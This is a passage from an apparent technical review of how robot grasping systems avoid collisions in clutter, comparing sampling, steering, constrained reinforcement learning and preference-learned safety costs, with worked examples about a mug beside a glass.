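The drawback is that most of the proposed grasps can be unusable. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Arm-Aware Guided Dexterous Grasp Generation with Arm-Agnostic Grasp Models*, using a diffusion model that proposes poses for a multi-fingered hand without accounting for the arm. In a simulated narrow corridor, only 15.3% of its grasps kept the arm clear of the obstacles, and only 8.9% were usable, meaning they also held the object. With about ten samples per object, the robot had no usable grasp for 45% of the 10,892 test objects.

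Drawing more samples can make up for a low yield. If 8.9% of samples are usable and samples are independent, about 32 give a 95% chance of at least one usable grasp. At a yield of 1%, it takes about 300. Rejection therefore works well if the generator is fast and good grasps are only uncommon, but it takes much more computation when they are rare.

Taunyazov, Lin and Soh (2023), in *GRaCE*, tried improving the candidates instead of discarding them. Their software estimates the probability that a grasp meets each of several criteria and combines the estimates. Leaving out a constant, the score is

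score = 4 × P(stable) + 2 × P(reachable) × P(collision-free) + P(suits the task)

The weights double with each step up in priority. The collision estimate is based on the distance between the scene and three boxes that represent the gripper. It changes steeply at 2.5 mm to match the motion planner's tolerance. The software then shifts each candidate at random, takes small steps towards a better score, keeps the best results and repeats.

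In simulation, 50 candidates improved in this way did about as well as 5,000 filtered ones, in roughly half the computing time. On a real arm, Taunyazov and colleagues gave the two methods similar amounts of time, which allowed 50 candidates for GRaCE and 1,000 for the filter. GRaCE succeeded in 65% of attempts to pick objects from a cluttered box, compared with 31% for the filter. In a second test, the robot had to take a utensil or tool from a bowl and hand it over. GRaCE succeeded in 57% of attempts and the filter in 33%. The filter found no acceptable grasp in 20% of its trials.

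These success rates don't directly show how often the robot hit something. The breakdown of failures counts collisions together with grasps that closed on nothing. In the box, these failures ended about 24% of GRaCE's attempts and 40% of the filter's. GRaCE probably collided less often, but we can't tell how much less from the combined figures.

### Penalising closeness during training

A robot that learns by trial and error can take clearance into account before it ever proposes a grasp. Chen and colleagues trained their hand by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which provides the exact position of every object. At each step the reward was

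reward = (c₁ · r_grasp + c₂ · r_pos) × (1 − r_neg), where r_neg = exp(−α · d)

The term r_grasp rewards progress in grasping and lifting the target, r_pos rewards keeping the fingers close to it, and c₁ and c₂ are positive weights. The variable d is the smallest distance to any non-target object's surface observed during the attempt. The constant α controls how quickly the penalty fades with distance.

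Chen and colleagues don't give a value for α, so this example assumes α = 100 per metre. For the close pass, with d = 3 mm, r_neg is exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.74, and the robot keeps 26% of its reward. For the rim grasp, with d = 3 cm, r_neg is exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, and the robot keeps 95%. If α were 1,000 per metre, the robot would keep 95% for the close pass too. Choosing α therefore determines how much clearance is enough, just as choosing a margin does.

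Multiplying the reward by the penalty, instead of subtracting the penalty, gives the robot less reason to stay still, since an idle robot has hardly any reward to multiply. Because the penalty uses the smallest distance from the whole attempt, the robot also can't scrape past the glass and then collect the full reward for the lift. However, once the hand has come within 3 mm of one object, coming within 3 mm of another doesn't reduce the reward further.

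The measurement is fairly rough. The software measures distances from 11 points on the fingers to 50 points spread over all the surrounding objects, which is three or four points per object in the most crowded training scenes. The distances still seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues hid the distances to non-target objects from the robot, it succeeded about as often but pressed harder and frequently came straight down through the clutter.

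The robot learned to grasp single objects first and then to grasp in clutter. A third stage of training addressed safety by ending an attempt, with a penalty, if the force on any fingertip exceeded a limit. The limit started at 200 of the simulator's units and dropped by 5 whenever the success rate was high enough, until it reached 50. In tests with unfamiliar objects and layouts, this stage reduced the average peak force from 80.6 to 43.2 and the success rate from 88.9% to 87.0%.

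Nearly halving the force is worth losing two percentage points of success, but force is a poor measure of how often the robot collides. The limit also applies to the pressure of the fingertips on the target. The trained robot deliberately nudges objects aside to reach a buried target, so it may touch its surroundings as often as before, only more gently, which would be fine for a box of toys.

A real robot can't look up the exact position of everything, so Chen and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate the first using images from one depth camera. The second policy moves in ways that kept a safe distance in simulation, but it doesn't compute distances, and nothing checks whether those movements still keep a safe distance. On a real arm, it lifted the target in 83.9% of 167 attempts, and nobody had to step in for safety. But the researchers had slowed the hand down and programmed it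 to rise if the force became too high. They didn't count collisions.

### Steering the generator while it runs

The third option leaves a trained generator unchanged and influences it while it produces grasps. At any denoising step of a diffusion model, software can predict the resulting grasp, work out how the arm would have to bend to reach it, and compute the clearance of that posture.

Jia and colleagues use the slope of the distance field to push each unfinished grasp away from obstacles. In the narrow corridor, this raised the share of grasps that kept the arm clear from 15.3% to 88.9%. The push also moves grasps away from those the model had learned to prefer, and the share of feasible grasps that held the object fell from 58% to 53%. This loss was small compared with the gain in usable grasps, whose share rose from 8.9% to 47.2%.

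A push of this kind works only over short distances. It can move a side grasp of the mug a few millimetres further from the glass, but it is unlikely to turn it into a rim grasp, because the hand would have to pass through worse positions on the way. *Steer2Grasp* gets round this by working on a population of unfinished grasps. It converts each clearance d into a reward,

r = tanh(d / s)

where s is a fixed distance that sets the scale. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If s is 2 cm, the push has a reward of −0.34, the close pass 0.15 and the rim grasp 0.91. A grasp 30 cm from everything would score 1.00, so the robot gains very little from going far out of its way. A weighted sum combines these rewards with a penalty for grasps that the arm can't fully reach.

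The software then resamples the population several times, copying grasps with high rewards and tending to drop those with low rewards. At the first resampling, the expected number of copies is proportional to exp(reward / τ), where τ controls how selective the process is. With τ at 0.25, a clearance weight of 1 and everything else equal, a rim grasp would leave about 21 times as many copies as a close pass. The software adds a little noise so that the copies aren't identical. Rim grasps can therefore take over the population without any side grasp turning into one.

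*Steer2Grasp* compares several methods on 18 objects, each in 50 simulated scenes, with a single arm. It uses GraspGen's generator and Jia and colleagues' method for gradient guidance.

| Method | Grasps in collision | Reachable and collision-free | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 76.2% | 15.6% | none |
| Rejection filter | 71.4% | 18.8% | 1.1 s |
| Best 50 of 150 samples | 56.9% | 41.1% | 1.5 s |
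| Gradient guidance | 31.5% | 57.7% | 11.2 s |
| Steering | 28.4% | 70.4% | 3.3 s |
| Steering with local refinement | 26.6% | 72.4% | 3.7 s |

After filtering, 71% of grasps still collide because the filter keeps any grasp whose total reward is positive. Ample clearance elsewhere, for instance between the arm's own links, can therefore outweigh a collision with a wall. A strict filter would remove every colliding grasp and leave about 8 of the original 50 per scene. After steering, it would leave about 35. Steering is best understood as a way to have more grasps left after strict filtering. The robot still needs a strict filter, because more than a quarter of the steered grasps collide.

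Removing the collision reward returned the collision rate almost to that of plain sampling, so the improvement comes from the geometry. But the test scenes had only a single object surrounded by up to four walls, which is much simpler than a shelf of glassware, and the collision rate covers only the arm's final posture at the grasp. In separate tests with a motion planner, most of the steered grasps also avoided collisions throughout the movement. On real arms, 30 of 36 attempts succeeded, including 17 of the 18 with a single arm.

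### What the cameras miss

In the simulated comparisons, the software had the exact shape of every obstacle. Jia and colleagues state this as an assumption, requiring the environment to consist of closed shapes with a well-defined distance field. A real robot has only a partial map, and its own hand blocks the view just as the fingers close in. Han and colleagues' planner, for example, often failed to complete paths that had looked clear in a partial point cloud.

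Transparent objects are worse because many depth cameras project infrared light and measure what comes back, and much of that light goes straight through a drinking glass. The glass may then appear as a hole in the image, or the camera may record the wall behind it. The computed clearance could be several centimetres when the true clearance is 3 mm.

Soft objects also cause the opposite problem. A collision check that treats a hanging cloth as a solid wall will rule out a path that would only brush against it. If the robot pushes against the cloth, the cloth changes shape and the map is out of date. Taunyazov and colleagues leave soft and deformable objects to future work and suggest that touch sensors might help.

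Human comparisons don't solve this on their own. A person watching a recording can see the glass and reject the grasp, but a reward model that receives the same defective point cloud can't take the glass into account. An ordinary colour image might show the glass, and either approach could take one as input.

Defenders of the geometric approach reply that maps are improving. Sundaralingam and colleagues fuse a series of depth images into a single volume with millimetre resolution and compute distances throughout the workspace, whereas an earlier tool, nvblox, computes them only in the blocks of space for which it has allocated memory. They report detecting up to 99% of real collisions, a measure called recall. That is impressive, but it is the best case, and fusion cannot recover a surface that none of the images recorded.

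Another reply is to predict what the camera can't see. *CADGrasp* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single depth image. A diffusion model trained on simulated scenes predicts the surface that would lie midway between the hand and its surroundings in a good grasp, and where the thumb and other fingers should touch the target. A second program then adjusts the hand to fit these predictions, keeping it on its own side of the surface. The robot therefore doesn't need a complete model of the objects.

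Zhang and colleagues tested the system in 670 simulated scenes, using objects from two collections. They compared it with DexGraspNet 2.0, an earlier diffusion model that predicts the hand's pose directly. The table gives the share of successful grasps.

| Objects and system | Dense (8–11 objects) | Random (1–10) | Loose (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraspNet-1Billion, CADGrasp | 86.5% | 85.5% | 80.1% |
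| GraspNet-1Billion, DexGraspNet 2.0 | 83.3% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| ShapeNet, CADGrasp | 79.3% | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| ShapeNet, DexGraspNet 2.0 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 73.5% |

CADGrasp did better in five of the six comparisons. Both systems succeeded more often in crowded scenes than in nearly empty ones, probably because the robot could pick up any object, and a scene with ten objects was more likely to contain an easy one. Chen and colleagues specified a target, and their camera-based policy's success rate fell from 90.8% with 4 to 8 unfamiliar objects to 74.2% with 16 to 25. Their test is more like fetching a particular mug from a crowded shelf.

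On a real arm, CADGrasp succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts and DexGraspNet 2.0 in 26 of 31, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report a collision rate in simulation or on the real arm. In simulation, they measure how far the hand sinks into objects, but only in the loose scenes, where there is at most one neighbour to hit. The predicted surface is also coarse for this purpose, because its cubes are 5 mm across and the close pass leaves a gap of 3 mm. Halving the size of the cubes hardly changed the success rate, but a 2 mm error near a glass wouldn't show up in that measure.

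### How close is too close

Even with a perfect map, someone has to choose the margin. The robot with 56 spheres has a margin of 1 cm, GRaCE switches at 2.5 mm, and the constraint in *cuRoboV2* as written only forbids overlap. The close pass fails the 1 cm test but passes the other two.

The order in which criteria are ranked matters as much as the margins. Taunyazov and colleagues ranked the collision criterion above reachability and then below it, using the same scenes and the same way of measuring distance. The average collision score of the resulting grasps was 0.89 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Both versions ranked stability first. Under their formula, a stable grasp that is certain to hit the glass scores 5 if it is reachable and suits the task, while one that misses the glass but is certain to drop the mug scores 3. The owner of the glass might prefer the second grasp.

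Advocates of the geometric approach have a good answer to part of this. They derive the margin from the robot's measured errors. Suppose the hand's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A planned clearance of 3 mm is then 0.6 standard deviations, so the finger will touch the glass in about 27% of attempts. Reducing that to 1% requires a planned clearance of 2.33 standard deviations, or about 12 mm. An engineer can measure the error by running the robot a few hundred times, which gives better estimates of these probabilities than any annotator could make by watching.

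But the 1% chance of contact was a choice. If the neighbouring object were a sponge, 20% might be acceptable, and a margin of about 4 mm would be enough. Using 12 mm for everything is safer but rules out more grasps. On the mug's shelf, it would exclude the close pass and keep the rim grasp. If another board were just above the mug, the rim would be out of reach and the robot might have no permitted grasp left. The calculation also covers only random errors in movement, so a 12 mm margin gives no protection against hitting a glass that is missing from the map.

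The remaining reply is to give each object its own weight or margin. None of the systems described here does this. GRaCE, *ClutterDexGrasp* and *Steer2Grasp* all treat a glass and a sponge at the same distance alike. Object-specific values would be easy to add to the formulas, for example by giving each kind of object its own α, provided the robot can recognise the objects. In a factory with a dozen known parts, an engineer could choose a sensible value for each in an afternoon, and asking people to compare recordings would waste their time.

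A kitchen has far more kinds of object, and the right penalty weight for a cup depends on whether it is full. People's comparisons are one reasonable source for these weights. The worked example with the glass and the sponge combined the two approaches, since software measured the clearance and people's choices determined how much each millimetre mattered. People would therefore have less to judge than the case for learned penalties suggests. They would not need to tell 3 mm from 3 cm, because the software could display the distance, but they would have to say how much they would mind if the robot hit the glass.

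## The case for a separate safety constraint

When a collision penalty is added to the task reward, a large enough gain elsewhere, such as task success, can outweigh it, whether the penalty comes from people's comparisons or a distance field. Advocates of a separate constraint object to adding the penalty to the task reward for this reason, but they are happy for both sources to inform what counts as unsafe.

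### What a single score trades away

With the weights from the worked example (w_s ≈ 3.04 and w_c ≈ 2.93), lifting the mug while touching the glass scores 0.11, just above the 0 for a clean failure. These weights are strict enough when a clean grasp is available, because even a clean grasp with a 4% chance of lifting the mug has an expected score of 0.12, so the robot would try it first. But if a board above the mug puts the rim out of reach and every remaining grasp touches the glass, the robot scores highest by touching the glass.

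Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.11 means that 53% of people would take the mug with the touch and 47% would go without the mug. A robot that always picks the highest score touches the glass every time, even though almost half of people would not have asked for that. The result is also sensitive to small changes in people's preferences. If 93% of people had preferred the wide berth to the 5 mm pass, instead of 90%, the weights would have been 3.43 and 3.45, the touching grasp would have scored just below zero, and the robot would not have touched the glass.

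Raising w_c by hand fixes this case but not the following one. Suppose there are two mugs, worth 3.04 each, and the robot can only take both at once by touching the glass. Taking both scores 3.15, while taking one without touching the glass scores 3.04. The robot therefore touches the glass even though a clean grasp exists, because the task became more valuable and the penalty stayed the same.

### Maximising success under a limit

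The alternative is to keep two scores. The reward covers the task, and a cost covers only the unsafe side of an attempt. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 if the attempt includes a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The designer sets a limit d, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the policy's average reward and J_C its average cost. With this cost, J_C is simply the collision rate, and a d of 0.02 allows a collision in 2% of attempts.

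Software usually solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is a price per unit of cost that rises and falls during training. The policy learns to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. Every so often, the software updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. The price goes up while the robot collides more often than the limit allows, and comes down, though never below zero, when it collides less often.

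Suppose a lift earns a reward of 1. Nine shelves out of ten offer a clean grasp, and on the tenth every grasp that reaches the mug hits something. Without a limit on collisions, the robot lifts the mug every time and collides in 10% of attempts. With a limit of 2%, each collision carries a penalty λ, so a lift on a blocked shelf is worth 1 − λ, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot collides on every blocked shelf when λ is below 1, which makes λ rise, and on none when λ is above 1, which makes it fall. As a result, λ hovers around 1, and on average the robot collides in about 2% of attempts and lifts the mug in about 92%.

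At any given moment, the robot is still maximising a weighted sum, but the limit on collisions now determines the weight, λ. A larger reward for success therefore doesn't permanently raise the collision rate. If the designer doubles the reward for a mug, λ rises to about 2 and the collision rate returns to 2%. With a fixed penalty of 1.5, the same change would have raised the collision rate from zero to 10%.

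A limit d on average collisions still allows some collisions if d is above zero, and the robot will reach that limit by colliding on the attempts where a collision gains the most. Someone who wants no broken glasses has to set d to zero or check each movement separately.

### The missing threshold

A constraint needs a limit, which comparisons alone can't supply. They determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score fits the comparisons equally well.

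Take the closeness penalty from the worked example as the cost. The rim grasp costs 0, the close pass 2.49 and the push 2.93. Suppose the robot has to reject anything with a cost above zero. If we subtract 1 from every cost, it rejects the close pass and the push. If we subtract 2.7, it rejects only the push, and if we subtract 3, it accepts everything. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well. (The original zero point came from the designer's 20 mm margin and not from anybody's answers.)

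Something else has to fix the constant. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use a second label that says whether each attempt was safe. They treat it as a comparison with an imaginary attempt that lies exactly on the limit, and they set the learned cost of that attempt to zero. If C is an attempt's learned cost, then

P(labelled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

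An attempt with a cost of zero has an even chance of being called safe. Suppose comparisons put the cost of the push 2 points above that of the close pass, and 70% of people call the close pass safe. The close pass then has a cost of −0.85 and the push has a cost of 1.15, so the model predicts that 24% of people will call the push safe. A handful of such labels is enough to set the cost of every attempt that people have compared.

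A real recording could replace the imaginary one. If the owner of the glass watches a grasp pass 10 mm from it and says that this is as close as she will accept, that grasp is assigned a cost of zero, and any grasp that looks more dangerous exceeds the limit. This requires only one answer, but the limit then depends entirely on that answer. A recording known only to be safe gives less information, because the limit could be anywhere above its cost.

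### Separate models for reward and cost

Collecting separate judgements about the task and about safety became prominent through work on chatbots. In *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judged which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model and the harmlessness judgements a cost model. As Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) explain in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, the method also uses a safety label for each answer, and then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward under a constraint on the cost. One answer can be more helpful than another but less harmless, just as the push is better than a clean failure at fetching the mug but less safe.

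Li, Ruan and Geng argue that cost models fitted in this way make robots look safer than they are. The constraint applies to the average cost, and comparisons provide little information about how bad the worst attempts were. For example, suppose nine out of ten attempts have a cost of −1, and in the tenth the robot knocks over the glass, which knocks over three others. If the model gives the tenth attempt a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the robot passes. If the model gives it 15, the average is 0.6 and the robot fails. Yet comparisons hardly distinguish the two costs, because in either case the model predicts that at least 99.7% of people will prefer one of the other attempts to the tenth. Real costs often have a long tail like this, since one collision tends to lead to more.

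Their system, PbCRL, corrects for this with what they call a dead zone. When someone labels an attempt unsafe, the usual loss is −ln σ(C), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. PbCRL replaces it with

loss = −ln σ(C − δ)

With δ at 1, an unsafe attempt that already has a cost of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes its cost up further. While the robot learns, the software adjusts δ until the number of attempts the model classifies as unsafe roughly matches the number labeled unsafe. The correction makes the model more cautious, but it is still a guess about the tail, because the training data doesn't specify whether the disaster should have a cost of 5 or 15.

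The main tests were simulations, including three in which a small robot had to reach a target, push a box or press a button, and each collision added 1 to its cost. Li, Ruan and Geng compared PbCRL with a method given the true cost, one using an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model, and RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost from feedback on short stretches of movement. The table gives the average cost per run, with the task reward in brackets.

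| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry cost | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push a box, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Press a button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The ordinary cost model let the robot exceed the limit by 20% to 35%. RLSF stayed far below the limit but achieved very little. PbCRL stayed just within it but lost some reward, mostly in the pushing task. The size of the dead zone matters, because a δ of 2 made the robot overcautious.

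A program answered all 20,000 queries in these tests without error by looking up the true cost. The results are therefore good evidence that the modified loss works better than the ordinary one, but they don't show whether it would do so with human labels. Those appear only in a smaller experiment on a language model, which reused the *Safe RLHF* data. The tests also allow a robot 20 to 40 collisions in a run of 1,000 steps, which is too many for a robot reaching onto a shelf that holds a glass.

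### One question or several

Gong and colleagues ran a test with people to see whether separate safety labels work better than asking which attempt they prefer overall. Their method, PreSa, uses pairwise preferences about the task and a safe-or-unsafe label for each recorded segment of movement. It scores each segment by how much likelier the movements are under the new policy than under the original one, much as EvolvingGrasp scores grasps. This avoids fitting a reward model and a cost model, whose errors can build up over a long movement.

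PreSa predicts that a recording is safe if its score is above the average for all recordings, and the further above, the more confident the prediction. Training fits the task preferences as closely as possible while keeping the average probability given to the correct safety labels above a set level, such as 95%. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint.

The constraint makes the robot less likely to repeat movements that people called unsafe, but it doesn't limit the number of collisions. Gong and colleagues prove that the safety score on the training data will be close to the score on new recordings from the same source. But a robot with a new policy gets into new situations, which the proof doesn't cover.

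The researchers first tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, using labels from a program and scaling the cost so that the limit was 1. PreSa's average costs in the three groups of tasks were 1.23, 0.81 and 0.51. A version of *Safe RLHF* adapted for control tasks earned more reward in every group, but its costs were 1.70, 1.49 and 1.25. PreSa was therefore safer, but its average cost still exceeded the limit in the largest group. It also depended on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of the safety labels in four of the tasks, the cost rose above the limit in two.

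The human test used two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, where the car had to arrive quickly without hitting anything. Labellers watched pairs of drives and answered three questions in separate sessions: which drive did the task better, whether each drive was safe, and which drive was better overall. PreSa learned from the answers to the first two questions, while another policy learned only from the overall preferences. People then judged new drives without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77% for the policy trained on overall preferences and 63% for the adapted *Safe RLHF*. PreSa's drives also did best on the task.

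The PreSa experiment is the most direct evidence for asking about preference and safety separately, and the only study in this line of work that trained a vehicle or robot on people's own safety labels. But it had only ten drives per method across three training runs, so the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be chance. PreSa also used three answers for every pair (one preference and two safety labels), while the other method used one, so the experiment can't show whether separating the questions helped or whether the extra answers did.

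### Recovering safety from mixed preferences

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, think the separate labels may be unnecessary. People want different things from a robot, but hardly anyone wants it to break glasses. If many people with different aims compare attempts, the preferences they share should reveal what they consider unsafe.

In this model, each person's score for an attempt is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. If each attempt has L steps and the personal part stays between −r and r per step, the personal parts of two attempts can differ by at most 2Lr. If K is larger than 2Lr, everyone prefers every safe attempt to every unsafe one, and a reward model fitted to enough comparisons will rank them the same way.

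This assumption is demanding because the proof covers only harms that nobody would accept for any gain. In the mug example, about half of people would accept touching the glass to get the mug, so touching it would not count as unsafe in this sense.

Even when the assumption holds, Lin and Brown advise against adding the learned reward to the reward for a new task. The robot collides if the learned reward has a small weight, but a large weight makes it pursue whatever the original labellers wanted, which may not be the new task. The problem gets worse when one group supplies most of the comparisons, because the learned ranking can then match that group's wishes completely.

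Lin and Brown learn a set of skills from the preferences, each a way of moving that some of the labellers liked. They then freeze the skills and train a second policy to choose among them, using only the new task's reward. The robot can't trade safety for success if none of its skills is unsafe. Lin and Brown disagree with the other researchers about which labels to collect, but they too keep safety separate from the task reward.

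The tests of this idea used six simulated tasks, again with labels from a program. Reward is measured relative to a method that was given the true safety penalty, and cost is measured relative to a robot that ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adding the learned reward at equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Choosing among skills (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
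| Adding a reward learned from safety comparisons only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills removed at least 97% of the cost using only mixed preferences. But the best result came from a method that learned from comparisons about safety alone and added the learned reward to the task reward. This suggests that clean safety labels can matter more than the choice between a sum and a constraint, at least when the task can be done safely. In these simulations it always could, since the method given the true penalty had almost no cost.

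### Written penalties and run-time filters

Some robots combine a learned reward with a written safety rule. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a robot that pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm while the arm moves. They used the Bradley–Terry model to learn the reward for progress from pairwise comparisons of camera images, and wrote a separate term to penalise excessive force. In the tests with people, trials stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons. The robot learned what success looks like from comparisons while the engineers specified what was unsafe, which is the reverse of the approach in the case for learned penalties.

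A vision-language model supplied 4,000 of the comparisons, and another 4,000 came from the assumption that a later image in a trial shows more progress than an earlier one, so no person made any of them. People took part in the trials, first to provide 192 recordings for training and then to test the result. In the test, 12 participants had sleeves pulled on 264 times, 168 of them by the new system, which covered 85% of the arm on average. In the trials that allowed a direct comparison, participants also rated its force and comfort better than those of two earlier systems. The study doesn't isolate the written penalty's contribution, because the system also gained force sensing and new training data.

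One of the earlier systems had a safety filter that predicted the force each proposed movement would cause and rejected movements if that force was above a limit. In simulation, this system covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% without the filter and 64% for the new system. Hao and colleagues think the filter failed because a moving arm makes forces hard to predict.

A filter is more dependable if it uses only what the robot can measure about itself. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained an arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm, a task in which contact with the hand is hard to avoid. Their filter caps the kinetic energy of the robot's hand:

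½ × m × v² ≤ 0.30 joules

For a mass m of 0.93 kg, the speed v can't exceed about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter slows the movement without changing its direction. The filter needs no training and works the same way however badly the policy performs. In 360 real handovers with 12 participants, the force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons, against a limit of 50.

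The filter is a simple example of a control barrier function, which restricts a movement more and more as it approaches a boundary. The same idea works for clearance. If h is the clearance minus the required margin, a filter can limit the finger's speed towards the glass to 2h per second. The finger can then approach at 60 mm per second with 30 mm to spare and at 6 mm per second with 3 mm to spare, and it has to stop at the margin. Unlike the energy cap, this filter needs the glass's position, so it fails when the cameras miss the glass.

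The energy cap wouldn't protect the glass very well on its own. The average force of an impact is the energy divided by the stopping distance. A palm that gives way by 6 mm stops the hand with about 50 newtons, but a glass wedged against the wall might stop it within 1 mm, which takes 300 newtons. The filter also made the arm less accurate, because it suppressed small corrections near the target. Only half of 30 test reaches ended within 1 cm of the goal, and an error of 1 cm turned the close pass into the push.

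*ContactRL* also contains the best evidence against constrained training. The policy behind the filter learned from a single hand-written reward. Apart from two smaller terms for smoothness and approach, a contact with a force of F newtons earned

500 + 2 × (50 − F)

A contact at 60 newtons, well over the limit, therefore earned 480 points, and the reward would have fallen to zero only at 300 newtons. In principle, this reward lets success outweigh almost any amount of force. In simulation, the robot nevertheless exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of cases and succeeded in 87% of attempts. SAC-Lagrangian, a method that uses a multiplier like λ, also exceeded the limit in 0.2% of cases but succeeded in only 56%. Constrained Policy Optimization, another established method, exceeded the limit in 2.4% of cases and succeeded in 33%.

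Researchers don't always tune rival methods as carefully as their own, so another team should repeat this comparison. Still, the result suggests that constrained training can be hard to get right. The single reward probably worked because the robot could always touch gently, and a gentle touch always earned more than a hard one. Advocates want the constraint for cases where no gentle touch is possible, such as a shelf on which every grasp hits the glass.

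### When no grasp is permitted

The main practical objection to hard limits is that a robot with a strict limit does nothing on that full shelf. Li, Ruan and Geng acknowledge that a tight limit can make a difficult task impossible, and they avoid the problem by giving harder tasks looser limits. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a glass is just as fragile on a full shelf, so the crowding doesn't justify a looser limit.

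A softer rule is to multiply instead of adding. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, choose the plan with the highest value of

P(the robot can carry it out) × P(the person is satisfied with how it moves)

If a robot ranks grasps by multiplying the probability that a grasp works by the probability that it satisfies the person, high feasibility can't make up for a satisfaction close to zero. A grasp that works 95% of the time but has a 5% chance of satisfying the owner of the glass scores about 0.05. A more careful grasp, with chances of 30% and 60%, scores 0.18, although its two probabilities add up to less. Thumm and colleagues get the second probability from code that a language model writes after reading the person's instruction, so their system needs no comparisons. In a test with 18 people, 94% preferred it to an earlier planner. But the product only ranks plans,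 so if every plan is bad, the robot still picks the best of them unless the product is exactly zero.

When it is zero, the software stops looking for a complete plan. Instead, it takes the best of several possible next steps and plans again from there. A robot could use the same procedure to clear the way, picking up the glass and putting it somewhere else before fetching the mug. While the robot is moving the glass, the glass is the target, so touching it is part of the task. Moving the glass first takes longer, needs free space, and adds a second pick during which the robot could hit something. If each pick has a 2% risk of a collision, the two together have a risk of about 4%.

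If the glass can't be moved either, the robot can ask its owner for permission. It could show the least bad grasp and what it expects to touch. The owner's yes or no would also label the grasp as safe or unsafe, which comparisons don't do. None of these studies tried clearing the way or asking on a crowded shelf, so it is unclear how often a robot would need to do either. In the example with one blocked shelf in ten, a robot with a limit of zero would have to ask in 10% of attempts if it couldn't clear the way. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a mug, but probably not in a warehouse with thousands of picks a day.

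## Whether people can judge near-contact reliably

Labelers can object to a grasp that came too close to a glass only if they can see how close it came. They usually watch recordings on a screen, where small gaps are hard to judge.

### What a labeller has to see

A close pass and a light brush can be hard to tell apart on video. If a video 640 pixels wide shows a one-metre stretch of the mug's shelf, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm, so the 3 mm gap in the close pass is about two pixels wide. At 20 frames per second, a finger moving at 20 cm per second travels 1 cm between frames, so a light brush can happen between frames. The labeller also has two videos to watch. The push is easier to spot because the glass ends up 7 mm, or about four pixels, from where it started.

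These figures assume that the camera faces the gap. An ordinary video has no depth, so if the finger passes behind the glass, the two overlap in the image whether they are 3 mm or 3 cm apart. The gripper can also hide the gap as it closes around the mug. A second camera angle helps, but the labeller then has to watch four videos for each pair.

Labels can therefore fail to reflect a contact or near miss because the labeller did not see it, saw it but chose the attempt that succeeded or moved more smoothly, or cares less about it than other people do.

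### How missed contacts shrink the penalty

In the worked example, 90% of people preferred attempt A, which cleared everything by 25 mm, to attempt B, which cleared everything by only 5 mm. Now suppose that 40% of labellers miss the difference and choose at random. The share who pick A becomes

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

When the share falls from 90% to 74%, the fitted gap between the two scores falls from ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05, and the penalty weight w_c falls from 2.93 to 1.39. More labels from the same kind of labeller won't help, because the share will settle at 74%.

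The robot's choices depend on the ratio between the penalty and the weight for success, w_s, so a smaller penalty would do little harm if w_s shrank in proportion. That is roughly what happens when people are careless about everything. But missing a gap is a selective error, because someone who doesn't notice how close B came to the glass can still see that B lifted the mug and that attempt C, the clean failure, did not. To that person B looks like a clean lift, which 95% of people would prefer to C under the model. The share preferring B to C therefore rises from 70% to 80%, and success looks more valuable relative to clearance than it really is.

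The last column of the table shows how likely a clean grasp must be to lift the mug before the robot prefers it to a grasp that is certain to lift the mug but touches the glass.

| Labellers | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C | w_s | w_c | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the gap | 90% | 70% | 3.04 | 2.93 | 4% |
| 40% guess on every pair | 74% | 62% | 1.54 | 1.39 | 9% |
| 40% miss only the gap | 74% | 80% | 2.44 | 1.39 | 43% |

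The robot's behaviour changes a great deal when people overlook small gaps but hardly at all when they are generally careless, even though both kinds of error produce the same 74% on the first comparison. A researcher who measures only label noise could easily miss the problem.

### What labelling aids changed

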